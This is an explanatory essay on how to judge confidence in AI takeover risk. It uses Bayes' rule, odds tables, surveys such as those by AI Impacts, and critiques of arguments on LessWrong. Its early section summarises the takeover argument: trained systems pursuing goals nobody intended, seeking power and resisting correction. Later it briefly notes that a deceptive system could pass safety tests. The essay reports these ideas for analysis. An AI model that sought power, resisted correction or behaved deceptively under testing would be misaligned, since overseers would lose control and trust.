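# Judging confidence about AI takeover risk when the arguments are contested

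## What confidence, calibration and argument strength mean

Researchers, company heads and commentators often state a probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will bring catastrophe on humanity, commonly called p(doom). The estimates that Grey and Segerie (2025) collected in *The AI Risk Spectrum* cover almost the whole range of possible probabilities. The investor Marc Andreessen gives 0% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun less than 0.01%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives more than 95% and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, gives 99.9%. Many well-informed people fall in between, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, at 46%. The list is second-hand, and Grey and Segerie caution that some of these people mean extinction by "doom"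 while others mean a permanent loss of human control, and that many give no time frame. These differences must explain part of the spread, but hardly all of it.

People at each end also think poorly of the reasoning at the other. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster regard AI as a controllable tool and think talk of catastrophe is overstated, while those in the other expect advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Asked what was implausible in a text Field supplied, one respondent answered, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that people can simply turn off an AI that behaves badly. The survey is a poor guide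 to how common each view is, because only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

It is unclear whether anyone could be justified in assigning AI takeover a probability of 95%, or of 0.01%, based on arguments that informed critics find weak. The question applies to very low probabilities as well as very high ones, because 0.1% is as confident a view as 99.9%.

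The dispute is about AI takeover, which means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. Those who expect it reason roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at planning, science and persuasion. Training shapes these systems' goals, which developers do not write by hand, and it can produce goals that nobody intended. For example, a system may learn to score well on the developers' chosen measure while defeating the measure's purpose. Whatever its goal, a capable system would pursue it better by staying switched on and acquiring money, computers and influence. Researchers call this tendency toward the same intermediate aims instrumental convergence. A system with unintended goals would therefore gain by seeking power and resisting correction, and a capable enough system would succeed. In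 a September 2026 statement quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Christiano said that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment I expect we will permanently lose control of it". Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. Critics reject one or more steps of this argument, and some reject all of them.

### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

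A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. It describes that person's opinion, so two people can have different credences in the same claim without either having miscalculated. A person's credence before taking a particular argument into account is called their prior.

Odds are more convenient than percentages for tracking how evidence changes a credence. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its denial. A credence of 20% gives odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

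Suppose a woman walks past a friend's house in the evening and thinks it 20% likely that he is home. Then she sees that the kitchen light is on. The light is on 90% of the evenings he is home, and 30% of the evenings he is out because he forgot to switch it off. Out of 100 such evenings, he is home on 20, with the light on for 18, and out on 80, with the light on for 24. He is therefore home on 18 of the 42 evenings when the light is on. Seeing the light raises her odds that he is home from 1:4 to 3:4, and her credence from 20% to about 43%.

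The odds tripled because the light is three times as probable if he is in (90%) as if he is out (30%). That figure of 3 is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The general rule follows in two lines. Write H for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. The probability that H and E are both true is P(H | E) × P(E), and it is also P(E | H) × P(H), so

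P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Dividing the upper line by the lower removes P(E) and leaves Bayes' rule in odds form:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the friend's lamp were on a timer and lit up every evening, the ratio would be 1, and the lighted window would not change her odds that he was at home, even though she would expect to see it if he were.

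Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds, and this amount of evidence is one bit. A ratio of 4 is two bits and a ratio of 8 is three. The light in the window provides about 1.6 bits. A weak argument is one with a likelihood ratio close to 1. An argument with a ratio of 1.1, for example, would raise a credence of 20% to just under 22%.

| Probability | Odds (for : against) | Bits away from an even chance |
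|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 : 9,999 | 13.3 below |
| 0.1% | 1 : 999 | 10.0 below |
| 1% | 1 : 99 | 6.6 below |
| 10% | 1 : 9 | 3.2 below |
| 20% | 1 : 4 | 2.0 below |
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 19 : 1 | 4.2 above |
| 99% | 99 : 1 | 6.6 above |
| 99.9% | 999 : 1 | 10.0 above |
| 99.99% | 9,999 : 1 | 13.3 above |

Near 0% and 100%, small differences in percentage can be large differences in odds. Yampolskiy's estimate appears as 99% in Field's paper, 99.9% in Grey and Segerie's list, and 99.99% in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The odds at 99.99% are about a hundred times the odds at 99%, so moving from one to the other would take as much evidence as moving from an even chance to 99%. A literal 0% means odds of zero, and zero times any likelihood ratio is zero, so no evidence could change the estimate of someone who really held it. Andreessen's 0% presumably means "negligible".

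### Calibration, resilience and the quality of an argument

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often such claims come true, over many forecasts. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance. A single day cannot show whether she is well calibrated. Good calibration also doesn't require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help people tell which days will be wet. The usual methods of scoring forecasts therefore also reward telling wet days from dry ones.

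Nobody can therefore be well calibrated about AI takeover alone, because it is a single event that either happens or doesn't. A person can have a track record on many other claims, but how far skill at judging those claims carries over to AI takeover is a separate question.

People arguing over a p(doom) tend not to distinguish how extreme the credence is, how resilient it is, how good the argument behind it is, and whether the claim is true. The odds table measures extremeness. Resilience is how little a credence would change with more evidence, and it can differ greatly between two people who state the same number. The entry *Credal resilience* on the Effective Altruism Forum illustrates this with two coins. Someone has tossed coin A thousands of times and found it fair. Coin B may be biased, in a direction nobody knows. The credence that the next toss will land heads is 50% for both. If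 each coin then lands heads four times in a row, the credence for coin B rises to 83%, assuming the person began by treating every possible bias as equally likely. The credence for coin A rises to 50.02%, assuming 10,000 earlier tosses split evenly.

Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends stating both an estimate and how much you expect further work to change it. In his example, he gives a famine a 12% chance this year but would expect that estimate to move by six points with another five hours' work. He argues against the more common habit of replacing the number with a vague word, because the listener then loses the estimate without learning how shaky it was. The speaker can also check a stated margin later by seeing how far further work moved the estimate.

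Hardly anyone who states a p(doom) says how resilient it is to new evidence, and misunderstandings follow. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, said publicly that he puts human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Many readers took this as they would a 10% crash rate from an aircraft engineer, who would have based the figure on thousands of flights. Axios explained that inside the AI laboratories, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers, presumably including himself, is "just making a wild guess". But a guess with low resilience is still a credence that a person can act on, so low resilience doesn't justify treating 10% as zero. It mainly raises the value of gathering more evidence, because that evidence is more likely to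 change the answer.

The strength of an argument does not by itself determine how probable its conclusion is. A strong argument can leave a claim improbable, since a likelihood ratio of 10 raises a credence of 1% to only about 9%. Someone can also have a high credence in a claim despite a weak argument for it, if they started high or have other evidence. So if a critic shows that an argument for takeover is weak, it should not have moved anyone far, but takeover may still be likely. Likewise, refuting a bad argument for safety does not show that takeover is likely. Many of Field's respondents seem to have made this distinction. Among them, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. The two shares add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both items, at least a fifth agreed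 with both.

A gambler who was certain a roulette wheel would land on red, and was right, had a true belief but no good reason for it. Similarly, whether or not an AI takeover happens within a century, the outcome alone would not show whether a person who put the risk at 10% had judged it well.

### Expecting to change one's mind

Credences also have to fit together over time. The woman outside her friend's house knows, before she looks at the window, what each outcome would do to her opinion. There is a 42% chance that the light is on, which would take her to 43%, and a 58% chance that it is off, which would take her down to about 3%. Weighted by those chances, the two possible later credences average 20%, where she already stands. This holds for any evidence:

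P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

Someone who expects, on average, to end up with a higher credence should raise it now. This principle is usually called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, the title of an entry on the forum LessWrong. Statisticians know it as the law of total expectation.

People can sometimes predict the direction in which their credence will move, contrary to a looser version of the principle that is often repeated. Carlsmith (2023) explains why in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, can be 99% sure that their credence will rise by one point. The remaining 1% chance is of a 99-point fall, so the expected change is zero.

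His example about AI uses GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote. Someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the probability of doom at 50%; if not, at 10%. Their credence today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. They have an 80% chance of becoming more worried, by 8 points, and a 20% chance of becoming less worried, by 32 points. Expecting to change their mind in this way is not irrational, but saying "10%" today while holding the same expectations would be, because the 80% chance of moving to 50% alone contributes 40 points to the average.

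Carlsmith thinks he made this kind of mistake. In an earlier report, he put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would build the relevant sort of advanced, agentic system by then at 65%. Together, the figures implied that if he saw such systems built, he would put the probability of catastrophe at about 8%. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he concluded that 5% had been too low.

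The same arithmetic limits the chance a person can give to a large change in their own credence. Suppose a person at credence p has a chance q of later reaching x times p. Those cases alone contribute q × x × p to the average, and the average is p, so q can be at most 1/x. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Someone at 0.01% on AI catastrophe can give at most a 1 in 100 chance to ever regarding 1% as reasonable. Carlsmith also applies the rule in the other direction, so someone at 99.99% must give less than about a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%. As the two coins show, extremeness and resilience are independent in the middle of the scale, but anyone who states a credence near 0% or 100% is also committed to its being hard to shift.

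People can check whether they accept that commitment. A sceptic might put the risk below one in a thousand because the case for doom lacks ordinary academic credentials, such as a paper in *Nature*. If the sceptic thinks such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing within some years, and would go above 1% on reading it, their credence today should already be above one in a thousand. Frequent swings in credence are suspect for the same reason. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay calculated that someone at 20% should see less than a 0.5% chance of their credence rising to 30% and falling back to 20% ten times.

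The rule applies only to changes that a person expects to make for good reasons. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they are on the plane. That person has no reason to raise it beforehand. Carlsmith thinks it is a judgement call whether the alarm someone expects to feel when faced with a very capable AI system is more like the phobia or more like learning something. He mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen more, and would equally trust a later self who turned out to be less afraid.

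Conservation of expected evidence also limits how people can interpret test results. If a system's misbehaviour in a safety test would raise someone's credence in takeover, then good behaviour in the same test must lower it, though perhaps by very little if a deceptive system would also be expected to behave well. Likewise, a sceptic who would be reassured by good behaviour must become at least slightly more worried after misbehaviour, even if they would blame it on a badly designed test.

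## Stating the claim and choosing a starting probability

Three estimates of 10% appeared in press coverage of AI risk in the autumn of 2026, each for a different event. Evan Hubinger gave a "more than 10%" chance of human extinction within a decade. The median answer in a survey of AI researchers was 10% for human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of AI causing over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, within five years without further safeguards. One severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, so a person could accept the last estimate and still think AI takeover almost impossible.

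People who want to compare credences need a claim that an optimist and a pessimist would judge the same way once its deadline has passed.

### Event, date and conditions

AI takeover and human extinction are different events, and either could happen without the other, so a credence in one does not determine a credence in the other. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, is talking about extinction, which he described to Scripps News as "literally everyone on the planet dying" (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people could survive (quoted in Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Extinction could also happen without AI takeover if terrorists used an obedient AI to design a virus that kills everyone.

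Some futures are hard to classify even after defining takeover. David Krueger, who heads the non-profit Evitable, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that as AI automates more of the economy, "we are handing over more and more power to it". People might hand over power willingly and gradually, then find that they cannot take it back. If takeover means lasting control against human wishes, this becomes a takeover once people want the power back and fail to get it. Someone who pictures a takeover as a sudden revolt might not count it, and would give a lower probability for that reason alone.

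The date attached to an estimate can easily change in reporting. The text of the Los Angeles Times article gives Hubinger's estimate as a chance of extinction "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but the summary above the text uses "this decade", which ends around 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030 and about 54% by 2100. The risk is unlikely to be that steady, because it depends on when companies build highly capable systems, but if an estimate has no date, readers have to guess across a range about that wide.

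An estimate may also assume that someone builds superhuman AI. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional claim and leaves open whether anyone will. Suppose two people agree that takeover is 40% likely if superhuman AI exists by 2050. One thinks it 50% likely that companies will have built it by then, and the other 5%. Their probabilities that superhuman AI is built by 2050 and takes over are therefore 20% and 2%. This tenfold difference comes entirely from their disagreement about how fast AI will progress, since they agree about how dangerous the technology would be.

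The last condition is whether anyone intervenes. A person might put takeover at 40% if nobody does, at 5% if governments and companies act effectively, and the chance of effective action at 70%. Their overall credence is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%, and they could honestly quote either 40% or 15.5% in an interview. If governments and companies did act effectively and no takeover followed, that would not refute the 40% estimate, which assumed no intervention. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), apparently the study behind NDTV's figure, reports separate estimates from 272 experts of harm over five years under two scenarios, one of which assumes pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

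With these choices made, the claim might read: "By the end of 2100, AI systems will have spent at least ten years in a position where no government or group of people could shut them down or overrule them, against the wishes of most people alive." Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained to Scripps News about predictions that nobody can prove or disprove. The dated claim partly answers her complaint, since survivors in 2101 could say whether it came true. A claim of extinction could only be disproved, because nobody would be left to confirm it.

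### How wording moved answers in the AI Impacts surveys

The best evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Each participant received one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about extinction, and all received a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

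| Event in the question (2023) | Gave it at least 10% | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 47% | 5% |
| The same, within a hundred years | 41% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 51% | 10% |
| If high-level machine intelligence exists, its long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 38% | 5% |

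Adding a deadline can only make an event less probable, and the share of respondents who answered 10% or above fell from 47% to 41%. Naming a cause should also lower the answers, because failure to control AI is only one way in which AI advances could lead to extinction, but respondents rated that version as more likely. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a specific story to be more probable than the broader event that includes it. The evidence for it here is weak. With samples of 1,321 and 661 people, chance alone would produce a four-point gap about one time in ten. The doubled median adds little evidence. People answer in round numbers, and about half of them say 10% or more, so a shift of a few points in that share is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

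The difference was clearer for the question about "extremely bad" effects, where the mean answer was 9%, against 16.2% for the undated extinction question. Respondents had to suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists, which should raise the probability of disaster if it changes it at all. The format is a likely reason for the lower answer, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, whereas they gave a single number for the extinction question.

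Wording affects forecasts of AI progress even more, and any claim that takeover will happen by a certain date depends on those forecasts. Respondents in 2023 gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues also found that people who named the year by which they expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. A 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, lists such framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys.

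AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the undated extinction question had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median had doubled in a year, but opinion had moved much less. Across all three versions of the question, the share of respondents giving at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51%. The gap between tasks and occupations also persisted, with even-chance dates of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

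About a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, which raises the worry that mostly alarmed people took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace answers with data from 2023. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is a good reply to the worry about who took part, but a weaker one to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which objected to the framing of the question. People who have hardly thought about a subject are presumably the easiest to sway by framing. Portfolio notes that in a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can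 think extinction 10% likely and still worry more about deepfakes from day to day.

At a public event at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a version of the undated question with "unimpeded" added in brackets. The median answer fell between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the added word as one possible cause of the gap, along with a self-selected audience, a different answer format and more than two years of AI progress. The comparison therefore cannot show how much the wording affected the answers.

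Careful wording will not remove most of the disagreement. Researchers who read the same undated question in 2023 gave answers from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

### Candidates for the starting probability

Once the claim is fixed, a person needs a credence to hold before counting the arguments. One proposal starts from the record of earlier technologies. People have feared many of them, from nuclear weapons to genetic engineering, and none has ended humanity or taken control of its future. Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a probability. If an outcome occurred in s of n comparable cases, and the person began by treating every underlying rate as equally likely, the probability of that outcome in the next case is

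(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This rule gives the 83% for coin B after four heads in four tosses, since (4 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 5/6. For 98 feared technologies and no catastrophe, it gives 1/100, or 1%.

The record of earlier technologies is less reassuring than it looks, partly because none of them could plan. Any historian will count zero human extinctions, however lucky humanity has been, because nobody would be left to record one. (This does not apply to takeovers that leave people alive.) Rare, very large events also cause most of the harm. In the discussion under Zoellner's *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that technology has on average made the world less violent, and another replied that a single event could outweigh that average.

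People who think planning is the important feature compare AI with a more capable species. Neanderthals and several other kinds of human disappeared as modern humans spread, though researchers still debate the causes. Someone who counts three such species and no exceptions gets (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80% from Laplace's rule. Chimpanzees survive, but people decide what happens to their forests, so they count as a case of takeover but not extinction. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that companies design AI systems, train them, and choose which ones to keep, while Neanderthals had no such control over modern humans. Customers and governments also have reasons to reject dangerous systems.

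Others hold that there are no comparable cases. One person replying to Zoellner's post argues that no species has ever created something smarter than itself, and settles on about 50% "for sheer lack of evidence either way". Laplace's rule also gives 1/2 when s and n are both zero. But a 50% based on ignorance depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Someone who treats extinction, survival under AI control and continued human control as equally likely gives the two bad outcomes a combined probability of two-thirds. Dates are a worse problem, because a person who gives 50% to takeover by 2050 and 50% to takeover by 2100, both for lack of evidence, has implied that it cannot happen between those years. People also can't give 50% to every unprecedented danger, because ten independent ones would leave humanity less than a one in a thousand chance of escaping them all.

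The remaining candidate is other people's opinion. Zoellner starts from 13%, the price on Manifold, a site where users bet on future events. A bettor who is right about extinction cannot collect, so the price may be too low. Expert figures vary with the group and the claim. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 exercise in which AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, gave 0.38%. An average of opinions is also an awkward starting point because most of the people surveyed have already heard the arguments for takeover, so anyone who starts from their average and then updates on those arguments counts them twice.

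A reference class is a set of comparable cases, and people rarely resolve disputes over which one to use. More data would not help much, because people agree on the facts about past technologies and past species but disagree over which similarities matter. Someone who regards AI as a controllable tool will compare it to past technologies, while someone who expects it to develop its own aims will compare it to past species, so choosing a class repeats the disagreement it was supposed to resolve.

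A person who is unsure which comparison is right can give each some weight, and that uncertainty is enough to rule out an extreme starting probability in either direction. If they give 90% weight to the record of technology, which implies a 1% risk, and 10% to the species comparison, which implies 80%, their starting probability is 8.9%. To start below 1%, they would have to give the species comparison a weight of less than about 1.25%, even if they thought the record of technology implied no risk. To start above 95%, they would have to give the record of technology a weight of less than about 5%, even if they thought the species comparison made takeover certain.

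### Who bears the burden of proof

Sceptics often say that people who predict catastrophe must prove their case, and that everyone else may assume survival until they do. Zoellner holds a mild form of this view, that anyone whose starting probability differs from the consensus should be able to explain why. One reply to his post grants that the arguments for doom are incomplete or bad, but adds that "the arguments for survival are equally incomplete and bad."

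Choosing a credence in AI takeover doesn't require a rule about the burden of proof. A court needs one because it must reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor, and because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. If an argument that AI will take over fails completely, the listener can stay at their starting probability. A person who puts takeover at 0.1% is making a confident claim that humans will keep control, and that claim needs support too.

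The sceptics are right that a danger needs something to single it out, because people can imagine endless catastrophes and nearly all of them should start far below 1%. But AI takeover is hard to place among those, since half the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. The reply about survival also has limits, because weak arguments on both sides leave each person's starting probability unchanged rather than making the two outcomes equally likely. Weak arguments about tomorrow's weather, for example, don't make rain in a desert 50% likely.

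The burden of proof fits more naturally in policy, where someone must justify the downsides of acting. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that even in policy, waiting doesn't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about how it will turn out.

### When the starting point decides the result

Suppose three people start with probabilities of takeover of 1%, 13% and 50%, and agree on the likelihood ratio that measures how strongly a set of arguments supports takeover. Each person multiplies their starting odds by that ratio to get new odds, then converts those to a probability.

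| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| 13% | 23.0% | 59.9% | 93.7% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 90.9% | 99.0% |

If the arguments have a ratio of 2, the three people's final probabilities range from 2% to 67%, depending almost entirely on where they started. Debating the arguments further is then mostly a waste of time unless it shows that they are much stronger or weaker. At a ratio of 100, all three think takeover is at least as likely as not.

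The person who started at 50% has 99 times the odds of the person who started at 1%, both before the evidence and in every column after it. Their percentages converge on the right of the table only because the scale is compressed near 100%. For any two people in a dispute, dividing the higher starting odds by the lower gives the likelihood ratio needed to bring the person with the lower odds up to where the other began. For starting probabilities of 13% and 1%, that ratio is about 15, so arguments with a ratio of 10 would leave the person who started at 1% still below 13%.

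Someone who hasn't settled on a starting probability but thinks the arguments have a ratio of 10 should still put takeover at roughly 9% or higher, because every cell in that column is at least that high. Only one of the nine cells is above 95%, and it requires a starting probability of 50% and a ratio of 100.

Running the calculation backwards shows how strong the evidence must be for a person to end up at either of two confident views.

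| Starting probability | Ratio in favour of takeover needed to reach 95% | Ratio against takeover needed to reach 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,881 | 101 |
| 13% | 127 | 1,494 |
| 50% | 19 | 9,999 |

Suppose a sceptic starts with a 1% probability of AI takeover because earlier technologies did no lasting harm. To lower that to about 0.01%, the sceptic needs further evidence that is about a hundred times more probable if humans keep control than if they lose it. The record of earlier technologies can't be counted again, because the 1% already reflects it. Someone who starts at 50% for lack of evidence needs less to reach 95% than the sceptic would, but still needs evidence that is 19 times more probable if humans lose control than if they keep it. A weak argument is not enough to reach either figure from these starting points.

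## Measuring how far one weak argument should move a view

The woman outside her friend's house could get her likelihood ratio by counting evenings, but nobody can count futures with and without an AI takeover, so the ratio for an argument about takeover has to come from judgement. That judgement is easier to check if we split it into two questions than if we ask how convincing the argument feels.

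### Turning an argument into a likelihood ratio

An argument can be evidence even if it contains no new observation, as many don't. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from such an argument, because she would already have drawn every conclusion that followed from what she knew. Real people miss most of those conclusions. When they check an argument and find no flaw, they learn that there is an argument for the conclusion that looks this good after a check, which may be more likely if the conclusion is true than if it is false.

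To estimate the likelihood ratio, a person first supposes that AI will take over and asks how likely it is that such an argument would exist and look this good. They then suppose that humans will keep control and ask the same question. The ratio is the first probability divided by the second. The second step is easy to skip, but it matters because an argument that fits a takeover perfectly may fit continued human control just as well, as a lamp on a timer lights up whether or not anyone is home.

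In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Logan Zoellner describes an argument he regards as typical. The argument is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, will be powerful, and powerful systems can do unpredictable things, so AGI "could doom us all."

If AI is going to take over, there is, say, a 99% chance that people would have thought of this argument by now and that its premises would look true. If humans are going to keep control, the argument would still exist in nearly every case, because people can make it about anything powerful, such as nuclear reactors, financial markets and genetic engineering, all of which have surprised the people in charge. The argument would look worse only if AI were turning out to be weak or easy to predict. If that possibility lowers the probability to 95% when humans keep control,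 the likelihood ratio is 99/95, or about 1.04, and a credence of 13% rises to 13.5%.

The argument gives very little reason to think that AGI will doom humanity. It better supports the claim that AGI *could*, and anyone who put the risk at exactly 0% should raise their estimate after hearing it.

Someone might reasonably think 95% is too high. Perhaps engineers learn to predict what their systems will do in many of the futures that go well, and signs of this would already be visible. The table shows how much the result depends on that judgement.

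| Chance the argument looks this good if AI takes over | Chance it looks this good if humans keep control | Likelihood ratio | Bits | A credence of 13% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 0.06 | 13.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 0.25 | 15.1% |
| 90% | 45% | 2 | 1 | 23.0% |
| 90% | 9% | 10 | 3.3 | 59.9% |

No probability is above 100%, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the chance that the argument would look this good if humans keep control. Someone willing to estimate only that chance can still set an upper limit on the argument's strength. If the chance is at least 50%, the argument can at most double the odds of an AI takeover, which is one bit of evidence.

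Swapping AI for another technology is a quick way to estimate the chance, and some arguments hold up better than Zoellner's example. In the discussion of *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a commenter called tailcalled argued that powerful organisations such as states consist of people, so they must keep people fed and informed to thrive. AI would weaken that dependence by doing the work instead. This argument doesn't apply to nuclear reactors, which don't replace farmers, clerks and soldiers. But an argument can be specific to AI and still have a low ratio. This one might look just as good in a future where people stopped doing most work but kept control through ownership, law or obedient machines. Zoellner replied that genocide and slavery were common in states that consisted entirely of people, so the dependence may never have protected people as well as the argument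 assumes.

His broader complaint was that arguments like tailcalled's assume one path for AI development and show only that this path is dangerous. One can account for this by weighting each path by its probability. Suppose someone who thinks takeover is 13% likely hears an argument that convinces them it is 60% likely on one path, while their estimate for every other path stays at 13%. If they think that path is 10% likely, their overall credence becomes 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 13% = 17.7%. If they think it is 50% likely, their overall credence becomes 36.5%. Two people who agree that the argument is excellent can therefore differ a lot in how much it changes their credence, and they would do better to discuss which path AI development will take.

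### Zoellner's one bit

Zoellner considers every argument for doom he knows either bad or weak. The bad ones are long lists of claims, most of them without evidence, and his main example is Yudkowsky's *A List of Lethalities*. He ignores these, which amounts to giving them a likelihood ratio of 1. The weak ones are variations on "powerful systems do unpredictable things". He counts them together as one bit of evidence because he thinks most of them rephrase the same point. He writes that this takes him from 13%, the market price he starts with, to 30%.

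One bit of evidence doubles the odds, and 13% is odds of 13 to 87. Doubling gives 26 to 87, or a probability of 23% (26/113). Getting from 13% to 30% would take a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, or roughly one and a half bits. Zoellner has therefore either made an arithmetic error or given the weak arguments more weight than he says.

His own estimate is 2–20%, not either of these figures. In the calculation, he grants for the sake of argument that nobody who bet on the market had ever heard that AGI might be dangerous. Since the bettors had heard it, adding even one bit to their price counts the weak arguments twice.

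One commenter thought the update was unreasonably small, given that people are now building AI and it has turned out not to be very hard. Zoellner answered that he already assumed about an 80% chance of AGI within a decade or two, and that market prices reflected this too. This partly answers the objection, because news that a person has already counted has a ratio of 1 for them. The same commenter accepted only the standard weak argument and put doom at 10–90% if strong AI arrives. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top would take a ratio of 81, so the argument can't determine where in the range someone stands.

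By the procedure above, one bit is generous for the example alone, because the argument would have to look this good in at most half the futures where humans keep control. Whether one bit is enough for the whole group depends on how much its arguments repeat each other.

Zoellner asks critics for a strong argument instead, one that fits in a sentence or two and makes only claims that are self-evident or backed by evidence. These conditions make an argument easy to check, but they don't measure its strength. His own example of a weak argument comes close to meeting both, since it is short and hardly anyone would deny that AGI would be powerful or that powerful systems can be unpredictable. It is weak because its premises would be about as true if humans kept control. Length is also a poor guide because, as a commenter called RobertM pointed out, how many sentences an argument needs depends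 largely on what the listener already accepts.

Zoellner's model of a strong argument has the same gap. Experts think nuclear power costs more than solar power. He thinks they are wrong, because regulators require nuclear plants to be as safe as possible, so the plants can never be cheap. But strict safety rules would exist whether or not nuclear power would be cheap without them, so this argument alone moves the odds only a little. He then lists questions whose answers would depend on whether he is right, such as what fraction of the cost comes from regulation and whether any country has built plants for less. If regulation accounted for 5% of the cost, that would be strong evidence against his view, and 80% would be strong evidence for it. An argument about AI takeover likewise gains strength by pointing to something observable that would probably look different if humans were going to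 keep control.

### Why confident people seem not to move

Suppose a person who expects AI takeover hears an objection that provides one bit of evidence, and halves their odds as they should. The result depends a great deal on the odds they started with.

| Credence in takeover before | After one bit against | Change in percentage points | Chance that humans keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | −16.7 | 50% → 66.7% |
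| 95% | 90.5% | −4.5 | 5% → 9.5% |
| 99% | 98.0% | −1.0 | 1% → 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | −0.1 | 0.1% → 0.2% |

Someone who drops from 99% to 98% confidence in AI takeover after hearing a decent objection has roughly halved their odds, just like someone who drops from 50% to 33%. The first person has also doubled the chance they give to humans keeping control, even though a one-point drop looks stubborn.

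The reason is visible in the algebra. If p is the old credence and r the likelihood ratio, Bayes' rule gives a new credence of pr / (pr + 1 − p). Subtracting p gives the change:

change = p × (1 − p) × (r − 1) / (pr + 1 − p)

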